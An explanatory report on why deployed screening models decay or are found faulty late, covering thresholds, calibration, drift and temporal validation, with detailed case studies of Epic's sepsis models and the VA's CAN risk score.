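# How AI systems for hiring, clinical triage and content moderation fail after deployment

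## How automated screening works and how it is judged

Automated screening uses a statistical model to sort more people or items than an organisation's staff could look at one by one. Employers use it to rank job applicants, hospitals use it on inpatients' records to identify patients who may be getting worse, and social media companies use it to find posts and accounts that break their rules. The models range from a regression on a dozen variables to a large language model, but they are used in much the same way. The model gives each person or item a risk score, a number that expresses how likely some outcome is. Once the score crosses a set threshold, the software pages a nurse, rejects an application or takes down a post. A person may then review some of the results.

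Human review falls mostly on the cases the model picked out, so staff tend to notice false alarms long before they notice missed cases. A nurse who answers an alert goes to a patient the model flagged, and nothing sends the nurse to the patients it missed. A recruiter reads the top of a ranked list. A moderator who handles appeals hears only from users whose posts were removed and who chose to appeal.

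### From label to deployment

Developers begin by choosing a label, the recorded outcome that the model will predict. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can define sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) by diagnosis codes, a surveillance definition, clinicians' notes or the treatment given, and that each choice yields a different model. A "good hire" is at least as hard to define. The label is often a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about.

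Developers then train the model, using an algorithm to fit it to past cases whose outcomes they know. They hold back part of the data as a test set to measure how the model does on cases outside the training data. The test set must not influence the model, but this rule is easy to break in practice. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (Camacho, 2025) describes a common breach, in which an analyst uses the whole dataset to pick the most promising variables before splitting it. The test cases have then helped shape the model, so the test result is too good.

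Setting the threshold means weighing the harm of false alarms against the benefit of correct ones. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Clinicians often use a threshold of 10%, and patients at or above it get the more extensive operation. A threshold *t* implies that a false alarm does *t*/(1 − *t*) as much harm as a correct alarm does good, so a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% (nineteen to one) to 40% (three to two), so the same model can lead to quite different decisions depending on who sets the threshold. In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured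 the share of decisions that flip when the threshold moves, which peaked at 49.1% on a set of 99,492 American hospital records of diabetes patients.

Deployment begins when a system's outputs start to affect real applicants, patients or users. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, clinical systems are usually deployed on the basis of a single aggregate accuracy figure from a held-out test set. Abdelqader and colleagues write that most clinical tools are never systematically re-evaluated after deployment.

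### The basic measures

ADNEX illustrates the measures well because Van Calster and colleagues give the full counts for 894 women whose data the developers had not used to build it. Of these women, 434 had a malignant tumour, so the base rate (the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs) was 49%. At the 10% threshold, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 did not. Of the 316 it did not flag, 20 had a malignant tumour.

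Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, 296 of 460, or 64%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, 414 of 578, or 72%. When an alert goes off, the clinician knows that the system flagged the patient but not whether the patient is a true case, so PPV is more useful than sensitivity at that point.

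Unlike these figures, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it at 0.91, even though no woman would then cross the 10% threshold. No AUROC is therefore high enough to show by itself that a model is good enough to use.

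Calibration covers what the AUROC leaves out: whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% turn out to have the outcome. Statisticians usually check this with a regression on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the predicted risk

The calibration slope is *b*, and its ideal value is 1. If the slope is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk people and too low for low-risk people. The calibration intercept is the value of *a* when *b* is held at 1, and its ideal value is 0. A negative intercept means the model overestimates risk on average, and a positive one means it underestimates risk. ADNEX had a high AUROC and a slope of 0.93, close to ideal, but its intercept was 0.81, reflecting 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted.

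Two models with similar AUROCs can select very different numbers of patients for treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, which another team had tested on two million patients. Their AUROCs were 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

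### What a change in the base rate does

Most screening looks for something much rarer than malignancy is among women already awaiting surgery. In an invented hospital with 10,000 patients, 3% of them ill, a model with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 180 of the 300 ill patients. It would also flag 10% of the 9,700 who are well, which makes 970 false alerts. Of the 1,150 patients flagged, 180 are ill, a PPV of about 16%. If the base rate were halved and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the PPV would fall to about 8%.

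| | 3% ill | 1.5% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 300 | 150 |
| True alerts | 180 | 90 |
| False alerts | 970 | 985 |
| All alerts | 1,150 | 1,075 |
| PPV | 15.7% | 8.4% |
| Alerts per true case | 6.4 | 11.9 |

Staff must now answer nearly twice as many alerts to find one ill patient, although sensitivity, specificity and AUROC have not changed. The total number of alerts has hardly changed either, so a manager who watched only that number would not notice the change. It does show up in calibration. If the predicted risks were exactly right before, the calibration slope is still 1 but the intercept is now about −0.7, and a patient with a predicted risk of 10% has a true risk of about 5%.

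The arithmetic assumes that there are fewer ill patients but that they look the same as before. In practice, a change of setting rarely alters only the share of patients who are ill. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease that was developed with data from centres where 31% of patients had the disease, then tested in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, although the higher base rate alone would be expected to make it underestimate risk.

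### Drift

Drift is a change after deployment in the data a system receives, or in how those data relate to the outcome. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives the usual definitions, which classify drift by what changes and what stays the same.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs. Different people or items arrive, but those with given characteristics are as likely as before to have the outcome, as when a hospital opens a trauma unit and gets younger patients. Prior probability shift is a change in the base rate. Cases and non-cases each look the same as before, but their proportions change, as in the invented hospital. Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, so the same evidence now points to something else. For example, a new treatment saves patients whose readings used to precede death, or users turn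 a harmless word into an insult. The categories overlap somewhat, because a change in the base rate also alters the chance of illness behind a given score. This is why the chance of illness for the patient above fell from 10% to 5%.

Sometimes record-keeping changes while the people stay the same. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) studied 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. During that period, American hospitals switched from the ICD-9 version of the international diagnosis codes to ICD-10. The researchers trained a separate model on each year's data to predict death in hospital and tested every model on all twelve years. The share of patients who died stayed stable, but the inputs and their relation to death both shifted around the switch. Models generally did better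 on years from their own side of the switch than on years from the other side, even though the researchers had translated the codes fairly carefully by grouping old and new ones into shared chapters. The break may look sharper than it was because the dates were anonymised and could be off by a year.

### Why a random split cannot reveal drift

The usual way to make a test set is to shuffle the old records and set some aside. If a hospital does this with records from 2018 to 2022, the test set and the remaining records will have the same mixture of years, coding habits, share of ill patients and relation between readings and illness. *Artificial Intelligence and Child Abuse and Neglect*, a systematic review, quotes methodological guidance that two such sets "differ only by chance". Because a change in 2020 appears equally in both sets and a change in 2023 appears in neither, the test does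 not show how well the model performs after conditions change. The calibration intercept does not reveal this problem either, since the average predicted risk in this kind of test matches the event rate more or less automatically.

How much a random split overstates a model's performance varies. Fahim, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Validation Changes the Apparent Public-Health Utility of Under-Five Mortality Prediction*, used four rounds of a Bangladeshi household survey, covering 33,962 births, to predict which children would die before the age of five. When they shuffled all the rounds together, their neural network had an AUROC of 0.775. When they trained it on 2011 and 2014, tuned it on 2017 and tested it on 2022, the AUROC was 0.730. A random split within 2022 alone gave 0.669, so a random split can also understate performance. When the researchers compared the pooled and time-ordered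 models on the same children, they found almost no gap, so most of the difference came from which children were in the test set. The time-ordered figure still matters to a planner, who will have to use the model on the later children.

In advertising, *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) reports that click-prediction models scored about 0.014 higher in AUROC on a random split than on the nearest time-ordered test. The difference ranged from slightly negative to 0.016 on other test days, and it nearly disappeared with a second starting date. Researchers often cannot make this comparison because their datasets lack timestamps. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 datasets commonly used to compare prediction methods. Of the 53 that were sound and might contain drift, only 15 had the timestamps needed to split them by date.

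Camacho's rule for a process that changes over time is that the test data should come later than the training data by as long as the model will run without an update. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, advise against splitting by date while a model is still in development, because training on the older records may produce a model of patients and care that no longer exist, and holding back the newest records wastes the most relevant data. They recommend developing the model on all the available data and evaluating it on new data later. Their objection is strongest when records are scarce. A hospital that has plenty of records and is about to start using a system would probably do better to follow Camacho's rule, because otherwise it would first learn how well the model works on later data by using it on its own patients. Either way,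 a test on old data can reveal only drift that has already happened, and detecting later drift requires continued checks after deployment.

### Decay and late discovery

A system that performs badly in its third year may have got worse, or it may have been bad from the start. Decay means the system worked acceptably in use and later stopped doing so, either because of drift or because the operator changed something around the model, such as the threshold or the number of reviewers. Late discovery means the fault was there at deployment but nobody found it until later. For example, the label may have stood for the wrong thing, or the test population may have been unlike the people or content the system handled in use.

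To tell whether a system has declined since deployment or performed poorly from the start, evaluators need an early and a late measurement from the same setting, and often only the late one exists. The developer's test result is a poor substitute for the early one because, as Abdelqader and colleagues note, held-out data from the same source almost always overstate real-world performance. If a model had an AUROC of 0.85 in development and has 0.70 on the ward three years later, it may have declined gradually or been at 0.70 from the first day. The outcomes needed to measure performance may also be missing; an employer, for example, never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. A system's outputs can also alter the records later used to evaluate it.

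The remedies also differ. Refitting on recent data can repair a model that has become less accurate because conditions changed after it was trained. If the label was wrong from the start, refitting only makes the model better at predicting that label.

### What the public record leaves out

Outsiders mostly learn of these failures from journalists, plaintiffs, regulators, or researchers with access to hospital records. The largest collection, the AI Incident Database, held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Hoffmann (2025) analyzes those incidents in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* and warns that the database depends on journalism, so it over-represents events that grab attention or fit a current debate, and its mix of cases may not match what happens in the world. The database also has trouble capturing harms that are not single events. For example, a ranking model that puts good applicants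 slightly too low, thousands of times, may produce no incident for anyone to report.

The academic literature probably has the opposite bias. Collins and colleagues suspect that researchers generally publish tests of a model on new data only when the results are favourable, and that developers are less likely to publish tests in which their own model did badly. These opposing biases do not cancel out to give a reliable failure rate. Exposed failures are good evidence of how a system can go wrong and how long that can last before anyone notices, but they cannot show how common failure is, because nobody has counted the systems that run unchecked.

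## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

A hospital can find out what a screening model missed more easily than an employer can, because the patients it did not flag remain in the hospital and their records show what happened next. Such records have revealed a lot about the Epic Sepsis Model. Its developer, Epic Systems, sells electronic health record software to 56% of American hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. They also cite research that links each hour of delay in treating sepsis to a 4% rise in mortality. An alert can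 therefore help much more if it arrives before anyone has noticed the illness than if it arrives afterwards.

### What the first version predicted

Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies each item of a patient's data by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic built it on about 405,000 patient encounters (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*) from three health systems between 2013 and 2015 (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*). Most papers say the software rescores every patient every 15 minutes, but *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) gives 20. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital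 chose 6.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, described two weaknesses in Epic's sepsis label in the university's statement. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, but billing habits vary between hospitals and even between departments. It also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognize sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

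Including antibiotic orders in the model's inputs made this worse. A doctor who suspects sepsis will often order antibiotics before the patient meets any formal definition. Suppose a doctor does so at 2:00, the score crosses the alert threshold at 2:15 and the patient meets the formal criteria at 3:00. An evaluator who compares the alert with the criteria will credit the model with 45 minutes' warning, although the doctor ordered antibiotics before the alert. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. The inputs contain information about the outcome being predicted, so the model looks accurate in a test but gives the clinician no new information.

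### The Michigan results

The first large independent test to attract wide attention was *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), published in June 2021. It examined 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients counted as having sepsis if they met either the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or a second definition that required abnormal readings as well as a diagnosis code, so billing codes alone were not enough.

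Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. At the threshold of 6, the model produced alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%. It flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. The positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

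The researchers also compared the model's alerts with the care clinicians were already giving. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics, so there were 38 hospitalizations with an alert for every patient whose treatment the alert might have hastened.

Epic disputed the study and told Healthcare IT News that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false positives. But it would also lower the model's sensitivity, which was already only 33%. Singh attributed the dispute to different definitions of sepsis and its onset, not to errors in Epic's calculations, and thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients or hospitals. Version 1 is therefore a case of late discovery, since the model's label and inputs had been there from the beginning and the Michigan data start in the year of its release.

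Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the model's apparent skill came from what clinicians had already done. They calculated its performance on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from October 2018 to December 2020 three times, with increasingly strict limits on which scores counted. The strictest version excluded every score after the first sign of treatment, meaning an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to judge how severe sepsis is).

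| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The last row matters most in practice, because in 85% of the sepsis cases clinicians had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. Blood cultures made the largest difference, with an AUROC of 0.53 when only scores from before the culture order were counted. Some of the fall may come from missing data, because an earlier cut-off leaves the model with less of the patient's record. A doctor may also order a lactate test without strongly suspecting sepsis. Even so, it is hard to call a tool an early warning system if it ranks patients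 no better than chance until clinicians start to treat them.

### Other hospitals

Michigan's hospital is a referral centre with unusually sick patients, so its results might not apply elsewhere. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarizes a 2023 study of nine hospitals that gives this objection some support. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful where patients are less sick.

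Results were also poor at Harris Health, Houston's public health system, which switched on version 1 in December 2022, eighteen months after the Michigan paper and a month after Epic had released version 2. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered all 145,885 adult visits to the system's two emergency departments in 2023. For sepsis within six hours of an alert, the sensitivity was 14.7% and the PPV 7.6%. The median lead time was zero minutes, and in half of the sepsis cases with an alert, the alert came after the sepsis had begun. This may be partly because the alert popped up only when a clinician opened the patient's chart.

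The six-hour figures are somewhat harsh because they count 1,703 alerts as false alarms even though the patients had sepsis during their stay, outside the six-hour window. Over the whole stay, sensitivity was 41.5% and PPV 31.4%, which is better than Michigan's result. However, those figures count alerts as correct even when they came too late to be a warning.

### The alert surge of early 2020

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' impression against alert counts. They collected scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems and aligned the data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. They counted alerts at a score threshold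 of 6, with at most one per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The number of patients had fallen by 35%, but the number of daily sepsis alerts had risen by 43%. Two weeks later, there were 1,504 alerts a day. The nurses were right about the volume of alerts, at least in the larger hospitals, where the share of patients with alerts generally rose. The change in that share varied more among smaller hospitals.

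The researchers suggest that the share of patients flagged may have risen because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, leaving patients who were sicker on average. A model that worked exactly as before would flag a larger share of them. The pandemic may also have caused drift, changing the patients so much that a model fitted to records from 2013 to 2015 stopped working. The study cannot establish this because the researchers did not measure the model's accuracy.

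The departure of healthy patients cannot fully explain the higher alert rate. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced the same 953 alerts a day as before, a share of 14%. For the count to reach 1,363, the hospitals must also have gained patients with high scores, and presumably many of these had COVID-19. Some of the new alerts may have correctly flagged patients in danger, since more than a quarter of those hospitalized in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Others may have been false alarms, if severe viral infection produced the readings that had once pointed to bacterial sepsis, and the counts are consistent with either explanation.

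Michigan's other data are weak evidence that the model's performance did not collapse. The AUROC was 0.63 in the study that ended in October 2019 and 0.62 in the one that ran to the end of 2020. But the two periods overlap, and more than half of the longer one came before the pandemic, so the overall figure could easily mask a few bad months.

Pausing the alerts was defensible whether or not the model had become less accurate, a distinction that may have mattered less to nurses than to statisticians. Hospitals had built their responses to these alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong routine for a COVID-19 patient. Each alert also took up time when staff had little to spare.

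### What version 2 changed

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in November 2022 to replace the original. The new version is a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. Epic stopped using billing codes to label sepsis cases in the training data and adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection. Hospitals can now retrain the model on data from their own patients.

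The new label still depends on clinicians' judgement. In the usual electronic form of Sepsis-3, an infection counts as suspected when clinicians have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated still count as non-cases, so evaluations that use this label cannot show whether the model would have caught them.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of version 2 so far. It covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems: Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had retrained the model locally, and the data come from the period just after each switched it on. To make the sites comparable, the researchers chose the threshold at each site that gave 60% sensitivity per stay. They then used those thresholds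 to judge each individual score by whether sepsis followed within four hours.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC, next four hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity, next four hours | 25% | 42% | 44% | 37% |
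| PPV, next four hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Alerts per true case, next four hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site and every threshold. The researchers could compare the two on the same patients because version 1 was still running silently at all four sites, where it had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. The worst defect of version 1 also seems much reduced. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, version 2 still had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90.

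Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, in 2024. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they counted only scores from before a culture or antibiotic order. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, though this was still far above the 0.47 of version 1 at Michigan. The choice of sepsis definition alone moved the AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94 on the same encounters, so hospitals should be wary of comparing figures from studies that define sepsis differently. The researchers checked for drift week by week and found none, but they had only five and a half months of data.

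The thresholds in the table show that a hospital cannot expect the same results as another hospital by using the same setting. Epic recommended starting the evaluation of version 2 at a threshold of 25, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). At Michigan, that threshold would catch fewer than 60% of the cases the study counted, because reaching 60% there took a threshold of 14. At Emory, it would catch more than 60%, with more false alarms.

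The 60% figure leaves out some sepsis cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored version 2's scores in the first hour of care unless a complete blood count was available, because those scores are unreliable. This excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there. Elsewhere, it excluded 10% to 20% of cases.

### Why the AUROC looks better than the alerts

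The model at MetroHealth had a high AUROC of 0.92, yet it produced 43 alerts for each true case. This is possible partly because the AUROC does not reflect how rare the cases are. Michigan's four-hour figures imply that only about 240 in every 100,000 scores came within the four hours before sepsis. With a sensitivity of 25%, the model flags 60 of these. With a specificity of 96%, it also flags 4% of the rest, or about 4,000. Staff would have to sort through nearly 70 high scores to find one that correctly warned of sepsis in the next four hours.

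The two figures also measure different things. The per-stay AUROC in effect uses each patient's highest score before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay if the patient never developed it. A high score therefore counts in the model's favor even if it came days before the illness. A nurse has to deal with each alert when it arrives, without knowing whether a higher score will follow.

Tuttle and colleagues calculated both kinds of figure for 31,951 hospitalizations in the Tufts system around Boston, where version 2 was running silently without local training. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction, where there were 24 false alerts for every true one. They argue that the per-patient method overstates the model's accuracy. For patients with sepsis, it uses only the eight hours before onset and discards any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis went home after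 a median of 4.7 hours, so most had little time to set off a false alarm.

The Tufts team's 0.62 is well below the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong, Currey and colleagues found for individual scores. The lack of local training may explain some of the difference, but the method probably explains more. The Tufts team calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so the fact that most sepsis appears soon after arrival did not raise their figure.

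Easy comparisons also raise the AUROC. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, so they were easy to rank below a septic patient. When Dutta and colleagues looked only at patients admitted from the emergency department, the group in which staff most need to tell who is at risk, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

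The figure of 69 alerts at Michigan overstates the number of trips to the bedside, because a patient who stays above the threshold for four hours produces 16 high scores, and most hospitals would not page a nurse for each one. If an alert counts as correct when the patient has sepsis at any time in the stay, the figure falls to between four and eight. Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, which greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the PPV remained low. At Tufts, the same rule lowered the AUROC per prediction to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

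Despite the improvement, many hospitals have not moved to version 2. Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1. Three months earlier, 78 organizations were using version 2 and 125 were using version 1. The work required to switch may explain some of the delay. Mass General Brigham had to match the model's inputs to its own records and retrain it on about 250,000 encounters before it could begin a silent test.

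### Whether alerts reduce deaths

None of these accuracy studies measured whether the alerts improved patients' outcomes, which also depend on how staff respond. Staff might ignore an accurate alert, and even a fairly inaccurate one could save lives if it led them to start treatment sooner.

The broadest evidence is favourable. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) pooled 22 studies with 19,580 patients. The risk of death was 19% lower where an alert system was in use (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%), and 22% lower for electronic alerts alone. Patients also received antibiotics and fluids sooner. But the systems ranged from simple rules to statistical models, so the result is weak evidence about Epic's product in particular. Only one of the 22 studies was randomized. Many of the others compared patients before and after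 a hospital introduced alerts, and other improvements in sepsis care over the same years could also explain the lower death rate. Alerts may also lead staff to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate among sepsis patients even if no additional patients survived.

The randomized study is the most interesting because it tested Epic's own alert, when only version 1 existed. MetroHealth ran the study in its emergency department, and Kim and colleagues report that it included 598 patients, all flagged by the model. When staff could see the alert, patients got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital. Epic pointed to this kind of result in its response to the study by Kamran and colleagues. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organizations had published evidence of the model's benefits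 in clinical settings with different workflows.

The trial and the Michigan results can both be right. In a crowded emergency department, a doctor who already suspects sepsis may still take an hour to give the patient antibiotics, and an alert may shorten that delay even if it adds no new information. The trial did not measure the burden of false alarms on everyone else in the department. It was also small and took place in a single emergency department, so it is weak evidence for using the alert throughout hundreds of hospitals.

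Larger studies exist for a related product, Epic's Deterioration Index, which estimates the risk of serious decline from any cause. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, a 2024 study of 9,938 patients at one academic hospital, used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients whose scores fell just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from the alert, so a difference in outcomes is good evidence that the alert caused it. The alerts, which brought nurses and physicians together to review the patient, were associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in the risk of a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. However, rapid-response calls and transfers are decisions by staff, who may see less need to call an emergency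 team when they have just reviewed the patient themselves.

In *NEJM AI* in July 2026, Nahass, Hanna and colleagues reported a study of deaths among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals. The main results given here come from the hospitals' owner, RWJBarnabas Health (2026). When a patient's score reached the highest-risk category, the software automatically notified a rapid-response team of critical care specialists. After the hospitals introduced this system, the share of high-risk stays with a rapid-response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%.

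The odds of death fell by 18% after adjustment for differences in risk. Calculated from the raw percentages, the fall is about 24%, so some of the apparent benefit came from differences between the earlier and later patients, and the adjustment may have missed some of those differences. The hospitals had also spent several years piloting the alerts and training clinicians, and the researchers credit the whole programme with the lower death rate. A hospital that used the same score without the training or the response teams would have little reason to expect the same result.

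## Clinical risk scores that lost accuracy over time

Few of the sepsis studies measured the same model in the same place at different times. The Veterans Health Administration (VA), the largest integrated health system in the United States, keeps records that make such comparisons possible. Every week, the VA uses its Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score to rank the veterans in its primary care by how likely they are to be hospitalized or die. According to *Automated EHR score to predict COVID-19 outcomes* (Osborne, Veigulis and colleagues, 2020), the VA developed the score to help care teams find the outpatients who most need extra attention.

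CAN is a set of logistic regressions that use a veteran's age, diagnoses, prescriptions, vital signs, laboratory results and past use of health care. The VA converts each predicted probability into a percentile from 0 to 99, so a score of 95 is a veteran's rank, not a 95% risk. *Frailty Trends in an Older Veteran Subpopulation* (Bhalla and Fawcett, 2023) reports that a score of 95 corresponds to a 32% to 36% probability of hospitalization within a year.

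### The veterans' score from 2016 to 2020

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest test of the score. It covers version 2.5, which the VA trained on records from 2016 and began using in January 2019. Kolla, Linn and colleagues applied the version's original weights to the records of 7.2 million veterans. They took one score per veteran each December from 2016 to 2020, for a total of 27.8 million observations, and checked who was hospitalized or died within 90 days. They counted veterans as high-risk if they scored 90 or more, a threshold the VA uses in several of its operations.

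Between the first and last December, the PPV fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false positive rate, the share of non-cases that the score flags, rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. The researchers estimate that this rise produced 18,288 more false positives. There were about 470,000 false positives in 2020, so the increase was roughly 4%.

| Scores from December | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
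| Average predicted risk | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Base rate | 3.76% | 3.88% | 3.89% | 3.13% | 2.97% |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 48% | 47% | 50% | 48% |
| PPV | 18.3% | 18.7% | 18.4% | 15.7% | 14.3% |

Kolla and colleagues found no significant change in any measure between the 2016 and 2018 scores, and they link the later decline to the pandemic. However, they divided the years into 2016 to 2018 and 2019 to 2020, so neither period includes the change from 2018 to 2019, which accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in PPV.

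The pandemic probably explains only part of the 20% fall in the base rate. Follow-up for the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, the month the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. According to *Preventive Cardiology in the Digital and COVID-19 Era*, VA hospitals admitted an estimated 42% fewer patients between March and April 2020. A drop that large in the last three of the 13 weeks of follow-up would lower total admissions by only about 10%.

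Another possible cause is the MISSION Act, which gave veterans wider access to private hospitals at the VA's expense from June 2019. *Intensive Care Unit Admissions Purchased or Delivered by Veterans* reports that intensive care stays at those hospitals rose sharply after the law took effect, while stays in the VA's own units fell steadily. If the outcome in the CAN data covers only the VA's own hospitals, some hospitalizations would have gone unrecorded even if veterans' health had not changed.

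### Why the PPV fell

The VA's threshold is a percentile, so it flags a tenth of patients however many of them are ill. The number of true positives is the sensitivity times the base rate times the number of patients. Dividing it by the number flagged gives the PPV, and the number of patients cancels out:

PPV = sensitivity × base rate ÷ share flagged

For December 2016, this gives a PPV of 48.4% × 3.76% ÷ 10%, or 18.2%. For December 2020, it gives 47.8% × 2.97% ÷ 10%, or 14.2%. The published figures are slightly higher because of rounding. If sensitivity had stayed at 48.4%, the PPV in 2020 would have been 14.4%. The lower base rate therefore accounts for 3.8 points of the 4.0-percentage-point fall in PPV, and the drop in sensitivity accounts for the rest.

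False positives rose because the high-risk list has a fixed number of places and there were fewer true cases to fill them. More places therefore went to people who neither entered hospital nor died in the next 90 days. Even if CAN had put every true case in the top tenth, its PPV would have fallen from 37.6% to 29.7%. To keep its actual PPV at 18.2% in 2020, its sensitivity would have had to rise from 48% to 61%.

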